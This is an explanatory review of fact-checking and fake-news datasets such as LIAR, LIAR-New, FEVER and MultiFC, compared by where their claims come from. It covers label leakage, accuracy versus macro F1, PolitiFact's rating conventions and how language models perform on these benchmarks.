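# Fake-news and fact-verification datasets compared by where their claims come from

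## What a claim dataset contains and what "domain" means

An automated fact-checking system tries to judge whether a claim is true. A claim is a statement of a sentence or two that someone can check against evidence, and the system gives it a veracity label: true, false, or a point on a finer scale. Researchers train these systems on datasets of claims that people have already judged, and measure progress by how often the system's label matches the human one. The datasets range from about a hundred claims to several hundred thousand, taken from sources as different as politicians' speeches, fact-checkers' archives, news websites, Wikipedia, and scientific papers.

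Where the claims come from matters because it largely determines who chose them, who judged them, and what a system would need to know to reach the same judgments. A high score on claims adapted from an encyclopedia is weak evidence that a system can check statistics quoted by a minister.

### From a statement to a record

On 6 January 2014, criminal barristers in Britain walked out of the courts over planned cuts to legal aid. Shailesh Vara, the minister responsible, said that the average full-time criminal barrister "is earning some £84,000". The fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4 (2014) checked this claim. Government figures on payments to 4,931 barristers gave a mean of £72,000 and a median of £56,000. Vara's figure was higher because it left out barristers who do only a little legal aid work. None of the three figures measured income, since the payments included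 sales tax and barristers still had to cover chambers rent, clerks, travel and insurance. The chair of the Criminal Bar Association put average earnings nearer £27,000, and Channel 4 rated Vara's claim "fiction".

In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) built a dataset of statements from Channel 4's blog and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. They recorded each statement with its speaker, date, verdict and web address. The two sites rate claims differently, so Vlachos and Riedel converted the verdicts to one five-point scale: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false. For example, "fiction" became "false". For claims that suited their purpose, they also listed the sources the journalists had used, typically statistical tables and official reports.

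They left out the journalists' written analysis. It might have helped a system learn how to get from sources to a verdict, but its wording revealed the verdict. For instance, Channel 4 had remarked on the "handy effect" of counting only full-time barristers. A program could detect the sarcasm and answer "false" without using any information about barristers' pay. This problem is called leakage, which means that a test includes information that reveals the answer and would be missing in real use.

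A one-word label also doesn't show why a claim is false. Vara's £84,000 was a mean of fees from public funds, not an invented number, and the head of the UK Statistics Authority later objected that the ministry should have used the median, according to Legal Futures' *UK Statistics Authority takes MoJ to task over “misleading” barrister earnings figures*. The claim used a doubtful kind of average and described the wrong quantity. Someone who sees only "false" in the dataset can't tell whether the claim had either of those faults or the number was made up.

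### The founding dataset

Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim "made in a particular context". When the British chancellor George Osborne said that real household disposable income was rising, for example, a checker had to know which country he meant and when he was speaking. The answer also depended on the period, because income had risen in the latest full year but fallen over the latest two quarters. Channel 4 rated the claim half true. Because of cases like this, Vlachos and Riedel treated the task as ordinal classification, in which the labels have an order and a near miss differs from a gross error.

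Many later datasets give a system less context than this. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, use the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can judge without knowing which senator. They had eight experts and an AI annotator rate claims from 29 datasets, and every annotator found that at least half of the claims could not be validly judged without searching for more information. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compares its own design with earlier datasets and finds that none of them records a reference time at which the label has to hold.

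Vlachos and Riedel examined 221 statements that the journalists had checked and judged 106 suitable. They excluded statements about causes (such as whether a law changed some statistic), about the future, and about things other than facts, such as whether a politician supports a policy. They also excluded claims whose verdict relied on material that was not online, such as private communications.

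This is why the literature gives two sizes for one dataset. Both have a basis, because the public release includes the suitability judgments. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) gives 221 statements, as do two surveys, *Fake news detection* (D'Ulizia et al., 2021) and *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (Murayama, 2021). *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) gives 106, as does *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022), whose co-author Vlachos helped make the dataset. The smaller number is better for the task as defined, because the full 221 include 115 statements that Vlachos and Riedel had rejected.

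The 2014 paper reports no experiments, only ideas for baselines, the simple methods against which to measure better ones:

- Train a classifier on the statements and their labels. Vlachos and Riedel expected this to fail, because the statements don't contain the world knowledge needed to judge them.
- Match a new claim to the most similar claims that journalists have already checked, and copy the label. This catches repetitions and paraphrases but can't handle anything new.
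- Treat a large text collection such as Wikipedia as the source of all true statements. That might work for a congressman's remark that Crimea was part of Russia until 1954, which Kliegman (2014), in *Why Crimea matters to Russia*, rated true for PolitiFact. It would not work for Osborne's claim, which takes calculation.

They preferred a fourth method, which follows how journalists work: extract the statements to check, turn each into questions, find the answers in relevant sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of claims from professional fact-checkers, stores its evidence in this form. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), each claim comes with question-and-answer pairs drawn from material published before the claim, to prevent leakage.

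Later datasets differ in how much they record about each claim. Thibault and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the datasets they gathered include dates. MultiFC, a collection from 26 fact-checking websites, is among the more detailed. One entry contains Donald Trump's claim that Mexico and Canada assemble cars from foreign parts and send them to the United States untaxed. It also records the label "distorts", the speaker, the fact-checker's name, a topic tag, and the dates of the claim and the article. The field for the reason behind the label is empty.

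Datasets also differ in the evidence they store, and some store none. MultiFC attaches the top ten Google results for each claim, but no annotator marked which ones are relevant, so Guo and colleagues warn that such evidence may include irrelevant pages and lack necessary ones. In other datasets, annotators marked the passages that settle the claim, known as gold evidence.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) traces how labels moved from the graded scale of 2014 to the three that are now standard: supported, refuted, and not enough information (NEI). The new labels are more modest. "Refuted" means that the evidence at hand contradicts the claim, and Guo and colleagues prefer it to "false" because systems often don't assess whether the evidence is correct.

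### Fake-news detection and fact verification

Murayama surveyed 118 datasets and sorted them mainly by two tasks. In fake-news detection, a system receives a news article or social media post and predicts whether it is fake without being given evidence, using the writing style, the publisher, the users who shared it or the way it spread. In fact verification, the system receives a claim, is either given evidence or has to find it (retrieval), and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

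The unit of judgment usually differs as well. A label on a whole article implies that its claims are all right or all wrong, an assumption that Guo and colleagues note human fact-checkers rarely make. The definitions also differ on intent. A widely used definition describes fake news as "a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false". Yet Murayama points out that most researchers take their labels from fact-checking sites, and most of those sites don't judge intent because it is so hard to establish, so the data mostly lack this information.

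Papers often blur fake-news detection and fact-checking. Wang presents LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by PolitiFact, as a benchmark for fake-news detection. Murayama also classifies the Vlachos and Riedel dataset as fake-news detection and describes it as "221 headlines", although Vlachos and Riedel called the task fact-checking and most of the items are things people said. D'Ulizia et al. put that dataset under fact-checking but list its contents as "fake news articles". They describe FEVER the same way, although its claims are sentences that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use veracity, claim credibility and fake-news prediction interchangeably.

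Thibault and colleagues sorted datasets by text length rather than by task. Of the 75 datasets they gathered, they evaluated 36 that consist of claims, which they define as one or two sentences, and 9 that consist of longer paragraphs. Length is a cruder criterion than task, but harder to get wrong. A dataset's name is a poor guide to its contents, so it is safer to look at what the labeller checked and what input the system receives.

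### Three meanings of "domain"

The word "domain" causes similar trouble, because papers use it for where someone found a claim, for what the claim is about, and for where the evidence lies. The three can vary independently:

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | What they are about | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlachos and Riedel | Statements checked by Channel 4 and PolitiFact | British and American public life | Official statistics and reports online |
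| FEVER | Sentences altered by annotators | Whatever Wikipedia covers | Wikipedia |
| Climate-FEVER | The internet | Climate | Wikipedia |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts | Climate | Scientific abstracts |
| SciFact | Experts writing for the dataset | Life sciences | Scientific abstracts |

Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck both contain claims about climate, but a system can search Wikipedia for evidence on the first and has to search 394,269 research abstracts for the second. FEVER also uses Wikipedia as evidence but otherwise has little in common with Climate-FEVER.

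*Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) labels each dataset's domain as Wikipedia, climate, science, health, forum or question. Climate and health are topics, a forum is a place where people post claims, and "question" refers to the material the claims were made from. D'Ulizia et al. use "news domain" to mean topic alone. For Augenstein and colleagues, a domain is the part of MultiFC that came from one fact-checking website, so two sites checking the same politicians on the same subjects count as two domains. Guo and colleagues call a setting "closed-domain" when the system is given the right evidence.

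Any report that a system "fails on a new domain" is therefore ambiguous until we know what changed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) does better than most by arranging four datasets in a grid by type of evidence and origin of claims. Even so, the paper puts AVeriTeC under "expert / curated" claims in the grid but calls its claims "real-world" in a table. Both descriptions are defensible, since people made the claims in public and fact-checkers then selected them.

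From here on, plain "domain" means the source of the claims, and "topic" means their subject.

### Natural and artificial claims

Vara's sentence is a natural claim, which means somebody said it for their own reasons before any dataset existed. An artificial claim is written for the dataset. For FEVER, paid annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce both true and false claims.

Artificial claims are easier to collect in large numbers because annotators can write them on demand, while natural claims have to be found and then laboriously checked. FEVER has 185,445 artificial claims, while Climate-FEVER has 1,535 natural ones. But artificial claims carry traces of how people made them. Pan and colleagues note that annotators often make minimal edits to the original sentence and rely on explicit negation, so a word like "not" can be a clue to the label. Artificial claims also have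 no real speaker, date or occasion to record.

The boundary between the two kinds of claim is not always clear. Pan et al. count SciFact's claims as natural, although experts wrote them, and do the same for FAVIQ's, which were converted from real users' questions. Augenstein et al. are stricter and say that FakeNewsNet's claims do not occur naturally because the dataset uses tweets as claims, but D'Ulizia et al. class the same dataset as "spontaneous", their word for natural. Claims taken from language models' answers, a newer kind used in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fit neither group well because they were neither asserted by a person nor written by an annotator.

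### Reading the scores

Two measures recur in this field, and they can disagree badly. Accuracy is the share of claims that a system labels correctly. Macro F1 starts from a separate score for each label. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

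Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test set has 100 claims: 70 supported, 20 refuted and 10 NEI. System A answers "supported" every time. System B actually tries.

| Label | Claims with this label | Times B uses it | Times B is right | F1 of B | F1 of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 56 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
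| Refuted | 20 | 28 | 14 | 0.58 | 0 |
| NEI | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.46 | 0 |

For refuted claims, B has a precision of 14/28, or 0.5, and a recall of 14/20, or 0.7, which gives an F1 of 0.58. Both systems label 70 claims correctly, for an accuracy of 0.70. But B has a macro F1 of 0.61, while A has 0.27 because it did not identify any of the false claims.

Usmanova and colleagues warn that accuracy and F-measure can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when the labels are very uneven. The choice of measure matters less when the labels are balanced. Wang reported only accuracy for LIAR, whose labels are fairly balanced, after finding that it matched the F-measure. Both measures depend on correct labels, and Thibault and colleagues argue that simply comparing the output of the best generative models with stored labels can now lead to invalid conclusions.

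The number of labels also affects how to interpret a score. A system that always gives the same answer can approach a macro F1 of 0.5 with two labels, but can't exceed 0.17 with six. A score of 0.45 is therefore poor on a true-or-false dataset but strong on a six-point scale.

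## Political statements rated by PolitiFact

Much of the research on natural claims relies on PolitiFact, an American website. Reporters at the St. Petersburg Times, a Florida newspaper, started it in 2007 to check what politicians say. The newspaper's nonprofit parent, the Poynter Institute, took over direct ownership in 2018. LIAR and several later datasets take both their claims and labels from PolitiFact's archive, so a system trained on them learns from PolitiFact's choice of what to check as well as from its verdicts.

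### How PolitiFact picks and rates statements

PolitiFact's journalists look for statements to check in transcripts, press releases, campaign brochures, television and social media, and they take suggestions from readers. They can't check everything, so they first ask the questions listed in PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*: whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true.

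These questions favour doubtful statements, so a senator's correct statement of an election date, for example, will rarely appear in the archive. The journalists try to cover both parties, without keeping count, but they more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements. The share of false claims in the archive therefore does not show how often politicians in general, or any one speaker or party, say false things.

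The reporter who researches a statement proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then join them, and the three editors decide the rating by majority vote. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker offered evidence, and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements, which they call its "jurisprudence". The speaker bears the burden of proof, and the editors base the rating on what people knew at the time of the statement.

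| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

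PolitiFact called its "mostly false" rating "barely true" until July 2011. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founding editor, explained in *A change in the meter* (2011) that many readers thought the old name put too much emphasis on "true". He noted that the national site had used the rating 267 times, for 13 percent of its verdicts. LIAR uses the old name for statements from before and after the change.

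### How LIAR turned ratings into records

Wang collected 12,836 statements through PolitiFact's API, most of them from 2007 to 2016. The statements average about 18 words. In one, Donald Trump said in the speech announcing his presidential campaign that gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and rated the remark "pants on fire". Each record also has the speaker's name, job, home state and party, the subject, the venue, and a count of the speaker's earlier ratings.

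Common venues include news releases, television and radio interviews, campaign speeches, TV advertisements, tweets, debates and Facebook posts. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats made 4,150. Another 2,185, including anonymous social media posts, have no party affiliation.

Wang divided the statements into 10,269 for training, 1,284 for validation (tuning a system before the final test) and 1,283 for testing. Some later papers use slightly fewer. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested on 1,267 because a loading error had merged several records. They judged that this had a negligible effect on their conclusions.

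Some labels in LIAR are wrong because Wang treated ratings from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter as duplicates of its truth ratings. The Flip-O-Meter rates whether an official has changed position on an issue. Wang merged "full flop" into false, "half flip" into half true, and "no flip" into true. A politician who has held a mistaken view for twenty years would therefore be rated "no flip", which LIAR records as "true".

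This merging probably explains some odd entries in LIAR, such as "On redistricting" and "On banning earmarks", which name an issue but contain no claim. Flip-O-Meter items could make up only about 2% of LIAR at most, because DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found just 298 of them in PolitiFact's whole archive up to October 2024 (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*).

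To check the labels, Wang reviewed a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with the journalists' ratings at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because Wang had access to the journalists' analysis, this high agreement indicates that their arguments were persuasive, but not that a second team would have reached the same ratings from the statements alone.

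### The original baselines

Wang's systems had to choose among the six labels without seeing any evidence:

| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 0.208 |
| Bidirectional LSTM (a neural network that reads words in sequence) | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 0.247 |
| Support vector machine | 0.255 |
| Convolutional network (a neural network that detects short word patterns) | 0.270 |
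| Convolutional network with all speaker and context data | 0.274 |

The best system that used only the text was six percentage points more accurate than always giving the same rating, so the wording of a political statement is a weak guide to its rating. Wang concluded that adding the speaker and context data brought significant improvements, but the results hardly support this. The gain was 0.004, or about five of the 1,283 test statements. On the validation set, the combined system scored 0.247, below the 0.260 for text alone. When Wang added the fields one at a time, each lowered the test score.

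### The credit-history leak

Wang warns that the "credit history", a count of a speaker's earlier ratings, also includes the statement a system is supposed to judge, so users have to subtract that statement's label before using the count. In the notes published with their extended version of the data, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) also describe the field as a total "including the current statement".

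The count of a speaker's ratings covers five ratings and leaves out "true". If PolitiFact has checked a speaker only once and rated the statement false, the record has a 1 under "false" and zeros elsewhere, so a program can read the answer from it. If the single rating was "true", all five numbers are zero, which also gives away the answer because any other rating would produce a 1. Subtracting the current label leaves both speakers with five zeros, so a program can no longer use the counts to tell them apart.

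The leak matters most for people whom PolitiFact has rarely checked. Mitt Romney's count includes 176 ratings, so one more hardly changes the pattern. But the archive that DeVerna and colleagues collected has 24,611 claims from 4,759 sources, an average of about five each. Since a few politicians account for hundreds of claims, many sources must have only one or two.

Subtracting is also easy to get wrong. Wang's paper lists the counts in the order pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true. According to Alhindi and colleagues, the order in the data file is barely true, false, half true, mostly true, pants on fire. Anyone who follows the paper's order will subtract from the wrong column for four of the five ratings.

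Wang doesn't report whether the 2017 experiments subtracted the current statement's label from the speaker's credit history. The results show no sign that the label leaked, since adding the credit history lowered accuracy from 0.270 to 0.241. But according to Pelrine and colleagues, later studies found that the credit history improved performance significantly, while most of the other speaker data did not. Those gains are hard to interpret unless a study's researchers state that they removed the current label.

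Pelrine and colleagues left even a corrected count out of their own experiments because PolitiFact doesn't sample statements at random. A speaker may have a bad record because journalists checked a few controversial falsehoods and ignored many ordinary true statements. A system that relies on the record will do well on other PolitiFact claims but will distrust nearly everything that person says. A new social media account has no record at all.

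### Adding evidence: LIAR-PLUS and LIAR-RAW

Alhindi and colleagues created LIAR-PLUS by adding a justification to each LIAR record. Their program took the section of PolitiFact's article headed "Our Ruling", or the last five sentences if there was no such section, and deleted every sentence that contained the verdict or a related word. The first version missed some of those words, so they extended the word list and released a second version in October 2018. Published scores on LIAR-PLUS may refer to either version.

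Even with the verdict deleted, a journalist's analysis still shows their opinion of the claim, which is why Vlachos and Riedel had left such analysis out. In LIAR-PLUS, PolitiFact's analysis of one statement concluded that the speaker's choice of a 1969 oil blowout as the last "major" one makes no scientific sense. That remark is almost enough to rule out "true", though it doesn't fully reveal the verdict, which was "half true". PolitiHop, another dataset made from PolitiFact's articles, marks the chain of sentences that leads to a verdict.

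LIAR-RAW, which Zhiwei Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the journalist's reasoning with unprocessed news reports and other web pages about the claim. This is closer to what a fact-checker starts with. The task is also harder, because the system has to pick out the relevant sentences itself and some of the reports may not contain enough evidence to judge the claim.

### LIAR-New and missing context

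Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New to test GPT-4 on claims that were unlikely to be in its training data. Most of that data ended in September 2021, so they collected 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between then and mid-November 2022. Two of the researchers translated every statement into French by hand.

Three annotators also recorded whether a reader could judge each statement without further context:

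- **Possible** (927 statements): the claim is clear, or whatever is missing makes little difference.
- **Hard** (581): important context is missing, but a reader might work it out. Pelrine and colleagues give the example "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", where one would have to find out which cut.
- **Impossible** (449): nobody could recover the missing context, or the statement makes no claim.

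By this count, more than half of the statements lack important context. The annotators found the distinction difficult. In a first attempt, when the only labels were "possible" and "impossible", two of them disagreed on 72 of 200 statements (a kappa of 0.31). They then added the middle category and a third annotator, and settled the sharpest disagreements by discussion.

The labels exposed a fault in an older kind of system. Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4, which received no training examples, with RoBERTa, a smaller language model that they had trained on LIAR. Both had to sort LIAR-New's statements into true and false, and the scores are macro F1:

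| Model | Possible | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa trained on LIAR | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did worse when statements had less context, as a person would. RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could judge from the text. It can't have been assessing their truth, so it was presumably using patterns in wording or subject that correlate with PolitiFact's ratings.

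Pelrine and colleagues also tried letting GPT-4 decline to answer. It declined on 906 statements, including 306 of the 449 impossible ones. Its macro F1 on the rest was 0.77, compared with 0.69 when it had to answer everything. On the original LIAR, it declined on 914 of the 1,267 test statements. LIAR has no context labels to check this against, but much of it probably consists of sentences like "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which PolitiFact could rate only because its reporters knew who was speaking and about what.

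### Why LIAR-New has so few true claims

According to Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets*, an earlier version of the 2025 guide, 55.67% of the claims in LIAR are true, but only 15.02% of those in LIAR-New. Both figures depend on counting "half true" as true, which is the usual way of reducing the six ratings to two. With only "true" and "mostly true" counted, the shares are about 35% and 8%. The full distribution shows a shift along the whole scale:

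| Rating | LIAR (2007–2016) | LIAR-New (2021–2022) | DeVerna and colleagues' sample (2007–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 16% | 2% | 10% |
| Mostly true | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| Half true | 21% | 8% | 15% |
| Mostly false | 16% | 12% | 15% |
| False | 20% | 55% | 31% |
| Pants on fire | 8% | 18% | 13% |

Pelrine and colleagues describe LIAR as "sampled to have relatively balanced classes", which would make part of the contrast artificial. But Wang mentions no such sampling, and the long-run figures suggest a real change at PolitiFact. In the sample from 2007 to 2024, 40% of claims were rated half true or better. If LIAR contains most of what PolitiFact published up to 2016, only about 23% of the later claims can have been rated that highly.

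The most likely reason is that PolitiFact began checking a different kind of material. It now has partnerships with Facebook and TikTok, which flag posts they suspect are inaccurate or misleading for PolitiFact to check. Facebook started its programme in December 2016, just as LIAR's coverage ends. These posts are already under suspicion when PolitiFact receives them, and many are very different from a statistic that a politician has misremembered.

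DeVerna and colleagues quote examples that show the difference. A member of Congress correctly said that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 had each cost the economy billions of dollars, while Facebook posts falsely claimed that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. But nobody has split the ratings in these datasets by type of source, so we don't know how much of the fall is due to social media.

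Accuracy on LIAR-New is not directly comparable with accuracy on LIAR because a larger share of its statements are false. A program that always answers "false" would be right on 85% of LIAR-New but only about 44% of LIAR. GPT-4 was right on 81% of LIAR-New, less often than that program, but its macro F1 was higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.46.

### Newer language models and the six ratings

With two labels, GPT-4 was a little more accurate on LIAR than earlier systems. The best previous accuracy was 62%, and Pelrine and colleagues reached 68% with GPT-4 after tuning the score at which an answer counted as "true". The results also depended on the version of GPT-4. With a simple true-or-false prompt, accuracy fell from 66.5% with the March 2023 version to 56.0% with the June version.

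DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the harder task of reproducing all six ratings. They drew claims from every year of the archive and compared results on the 6,137 for which every model gave a valid answer. Each model received the claim, the name of its source, and PolitiFact's definitions of the ratings, and could also answer "not enough information".

The models worked either from memory or with web search, if they had it. In a further condition, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had condensed each article into a paragraph, and a search program supplied the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. These are some of the macro F1 scores, with six summaries in the last column:

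| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when answering from memory, and the smallest scored below 0.17, the highest score possible by always giving the same answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not reliably do better. Where they did, the average gain was 0.06.

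DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, but the gains differed by model. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, while the Gemini models scored slightly worse with it and almost never cited a page. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so much of its improvement may have come from finding the published verdict.

Every summary ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the rating, and the search program included the right article's summary among the six for 98% of the claims. A model could therefore get the answer by recognising which summary matched the claim and copying the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can map evidence to correct labels when they have good information, but this experiment can't establish that, because the models did not have to use the evidence.

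It does test lookup, the matching method from Vlachos and Riedel's list, which does not help with new claims. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

An experiment by Pelrine and colleagues comes closer to separating the two abilities. They gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article for each LIAR-New claim and asked it only whether the claim was true or false. The August 2023 version had a macro F1 of 0.99 with the full article and 0.91 after they removed the final verdict. So the model could usually infer the verdict from the rest of the article, which still included the journalist's selection of evidence and argument. Nobody has reported the same comparison with PolitiFact's six ratings.

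All 15 models in DeVerna's study date from 2024 or early 2025, and results from 2026 suggest the task remains difficult without evidence. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, none of them rated half true. The model rated how misleading each claim was, and the researchers chose a cut-off to separate true from false. It correctly classified 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.70. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly better.

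That is close to GPT-4's 0.69 on LIAR-New three years earlier, although the claims and prompts differ and leaving out "half true" should have made the task easier. Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4 labelled too many of LIAR's statements true. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, labels too many statements false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports the same tendency in a separate test, in which GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68–70% of true claims false. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the seven commercial models in that test, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims) of 0.79.

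### "Half true" or "mostly true"

Both "mostly true" and "half true" can describe a statement whose numbers are right but which leaves something out. An editor has to choose between them by deciding how important the omission is, so some errors in predicting PolitiFact's six ratings may not be errors about facts.

PolitiFact's history suggests that this is partly a matter of judgment. In *Behind the Meter*, Adair (2007) defined a half-true statement as "accurate" but lacking important details. The later definition changed "accurate" to "partially accurate". In 2012 PolitiFact rated a claim by Senator Marco Rubio mostly true, but many readers objected, and the editors changed the rating to half true after further discussion and reporting. They explained in a note, quoted in Mediaite's *PolitiFact Re-Evaluates Marco Rubio Ruling, Changes ‘Mostly True’ To ‘Half True’*, that the debate was over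 whether to judge the literal statement or "the underlying point".

Critics see bias in how PolitiFact rates claims. The conservative outlet Human Events complained that PolitiFact's Ohio reporter had called a Republican spokeswoman's figure for spending in a Senate race "literally true" and still rated her claim half true. It argued that the checkers had replaced her claim with one of their own. PolitiFact's definitions allow a half-true rating for an accurate figure that is misleading without context, but they don't specify how much context a speaker must give.

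The ratings may also be learnable by a model. PolitiFact's editors work from written definitions, consult their past decisions, and need two votes out of three, so their ratings should follow a pattern even if another newsroom would have chosen a different standard. Pelrine and colleagues found that RoBERTa was better at telling true from false when they trained it on all six ratings (a macro F1 of 0.64 on LIAR-New, compared with 0.60), so the finer distinctions are not just noise. But RoBERTa also did well on impossible claims, which shows that a model can learn PolitiFact's habits without learning to check claims.

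PolitiFact's ratings seem to combine fact and editorial convention. A model with the right documents could find out whether a minister's average left out part-time barristers. But whether that omission makes the claim half true or mostly true depends on a convention, which a model can predict from past ratings but not from evidence about barristers. Six-label scores therefore measure agreement with PolitiFact's editors, and the highest score that honest checking could achieve is unknown. To estimate it, a second panel of editors would have to rate the same statements without seeing the first panel's verdicts.

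The disagreement also extends beyond the middle of the scale. Two annotators working with Thibault and colleagues examined 100 LIAR-New answers that a GPT-4 system with web search had supposedly got wrong. They agreed that the system's reasoning was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset's text didn't mention the video, and the statement on its own was true.

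Macro F1 treats all mistakes alike, penalising "mostly true" as much as "pants on fire" when the recorded rating is "half true". *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that draws on more recent claims, instead uses mean squared error, which penalises an answer more the further it is from the recorded rating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error on that benchmark, both with and without web search.

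## Claims collected from many fact-checking organisations

PolitiFact's editors apply one scale to every statement, but other fact-checkers use different scales. HuffPost Canada rated claims from "a little baloney" to "a lot of baloney", and Gossip Cop, which checked celebrity news, gave scores from 0 to 10. Combining such archives gives researchers more claims, on more subjects and in more languages, but the verdicts are not on a common scale.

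### Building MultiFC

Augenstein and colleagues started from two lists of active English-language fact-checking sites, one from Wikipedia and one from the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre. Their program downloaded 43,837 entries, with the speaker, dates and full article where available. They left out sites with few or no labels, and deleted sentences in the claims that gave away the verdict. The largest group removed was 5,460 PolitiFact articles without a rating. Of the remaining 36,534 claims, they kept the 34,918 whose label occurred at least five times. The sites used 165 different labels in total.

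The 26 fact-checking websites usually cited for MultiFC include PolitiFact twice, once for its rated statements and once for 1,361 campaign promises. The promises have labels such as "promise kept", "stalled" and "in the works", which don't indicate whether a claim is true. PolitiFact's statements make up 44% of the dataset, and adding Snopes, Truth or Fiction and Gossip Cop brings the share to about 80%.

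These other large sites include material that LIAR lacks. Augenstein and colleagues used a program to link the names in claims to Wikipedia pages. The United States and Barack Obama appeared most often, but Brad Pitt appeared 180 times and Jennifer Aniston 163, about as often as Iran and Canada.

Each claim is stored with the ten Google results returned when the claim itself was the query. The paper's models read only the snippets, the short extracts on the results page, because full pages are long and often contain tables, images or video.

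### One model for scales that don't match

Converting 165 labels to one scale by hand would have been possible, but the sites' guidelines often don't make clear how their labels correspond. Augenstein and colleagues had the model learn the correspondence instead, using label embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents an item, so that similar items have similar vectors. The method has three steps:

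1. A neural network reads the claim and its snippets and produces a vector *h*.
2. Every label from every site has its own vector *l*, of the same length. The model scores how well a label fits by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results: score = *l* · *h*.
3. The model turns the scores into probabilities, counting only the labels that the claim's own site uses: p(*l*) = exp(*l* · *h*) / Σ exp(*l′* · *h*), where the sum runs over that site's labels.

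Suppose a claim's vector is (−2, 1). One site's labels have the vectors (−1, 0) for "false", (0, 1) for "half true" and (1, 0) for "true". Their scores are 2, 1 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Another site has only two labels, "fiction" (−0.9, 0.1) and "fact" (0.9, 0.1). The same claim vector gives them scores of 1.9 and −1.7, or probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03.

Training adjusts all the vectors so that the correct label scores higher. If the claims that one site calls "fiction" resemble those that another calls "false", the two labels get similar vectors without anyone matching them by hand, and a site with 50 claims benefits from a site with 15,000. But the resemblance is between texts, so two labels could also get similar vectors because the sites use them for claims about the same subjects.

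Augenstein and colleagues compared three designs. The scores are averages over the sites, and micro F1 is the same as accuracy when every claim has exactly one label:

| Design | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each site | 0.527 | 0.388 |
| One shared network, with a separate output layer for each site | 0.556 | 0.448 |
| One shared network with label embeddings | 0.625 | 0.492 |

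Most of the gain in macro F1 came from sharing the network, and label embeddings added another 0.044.

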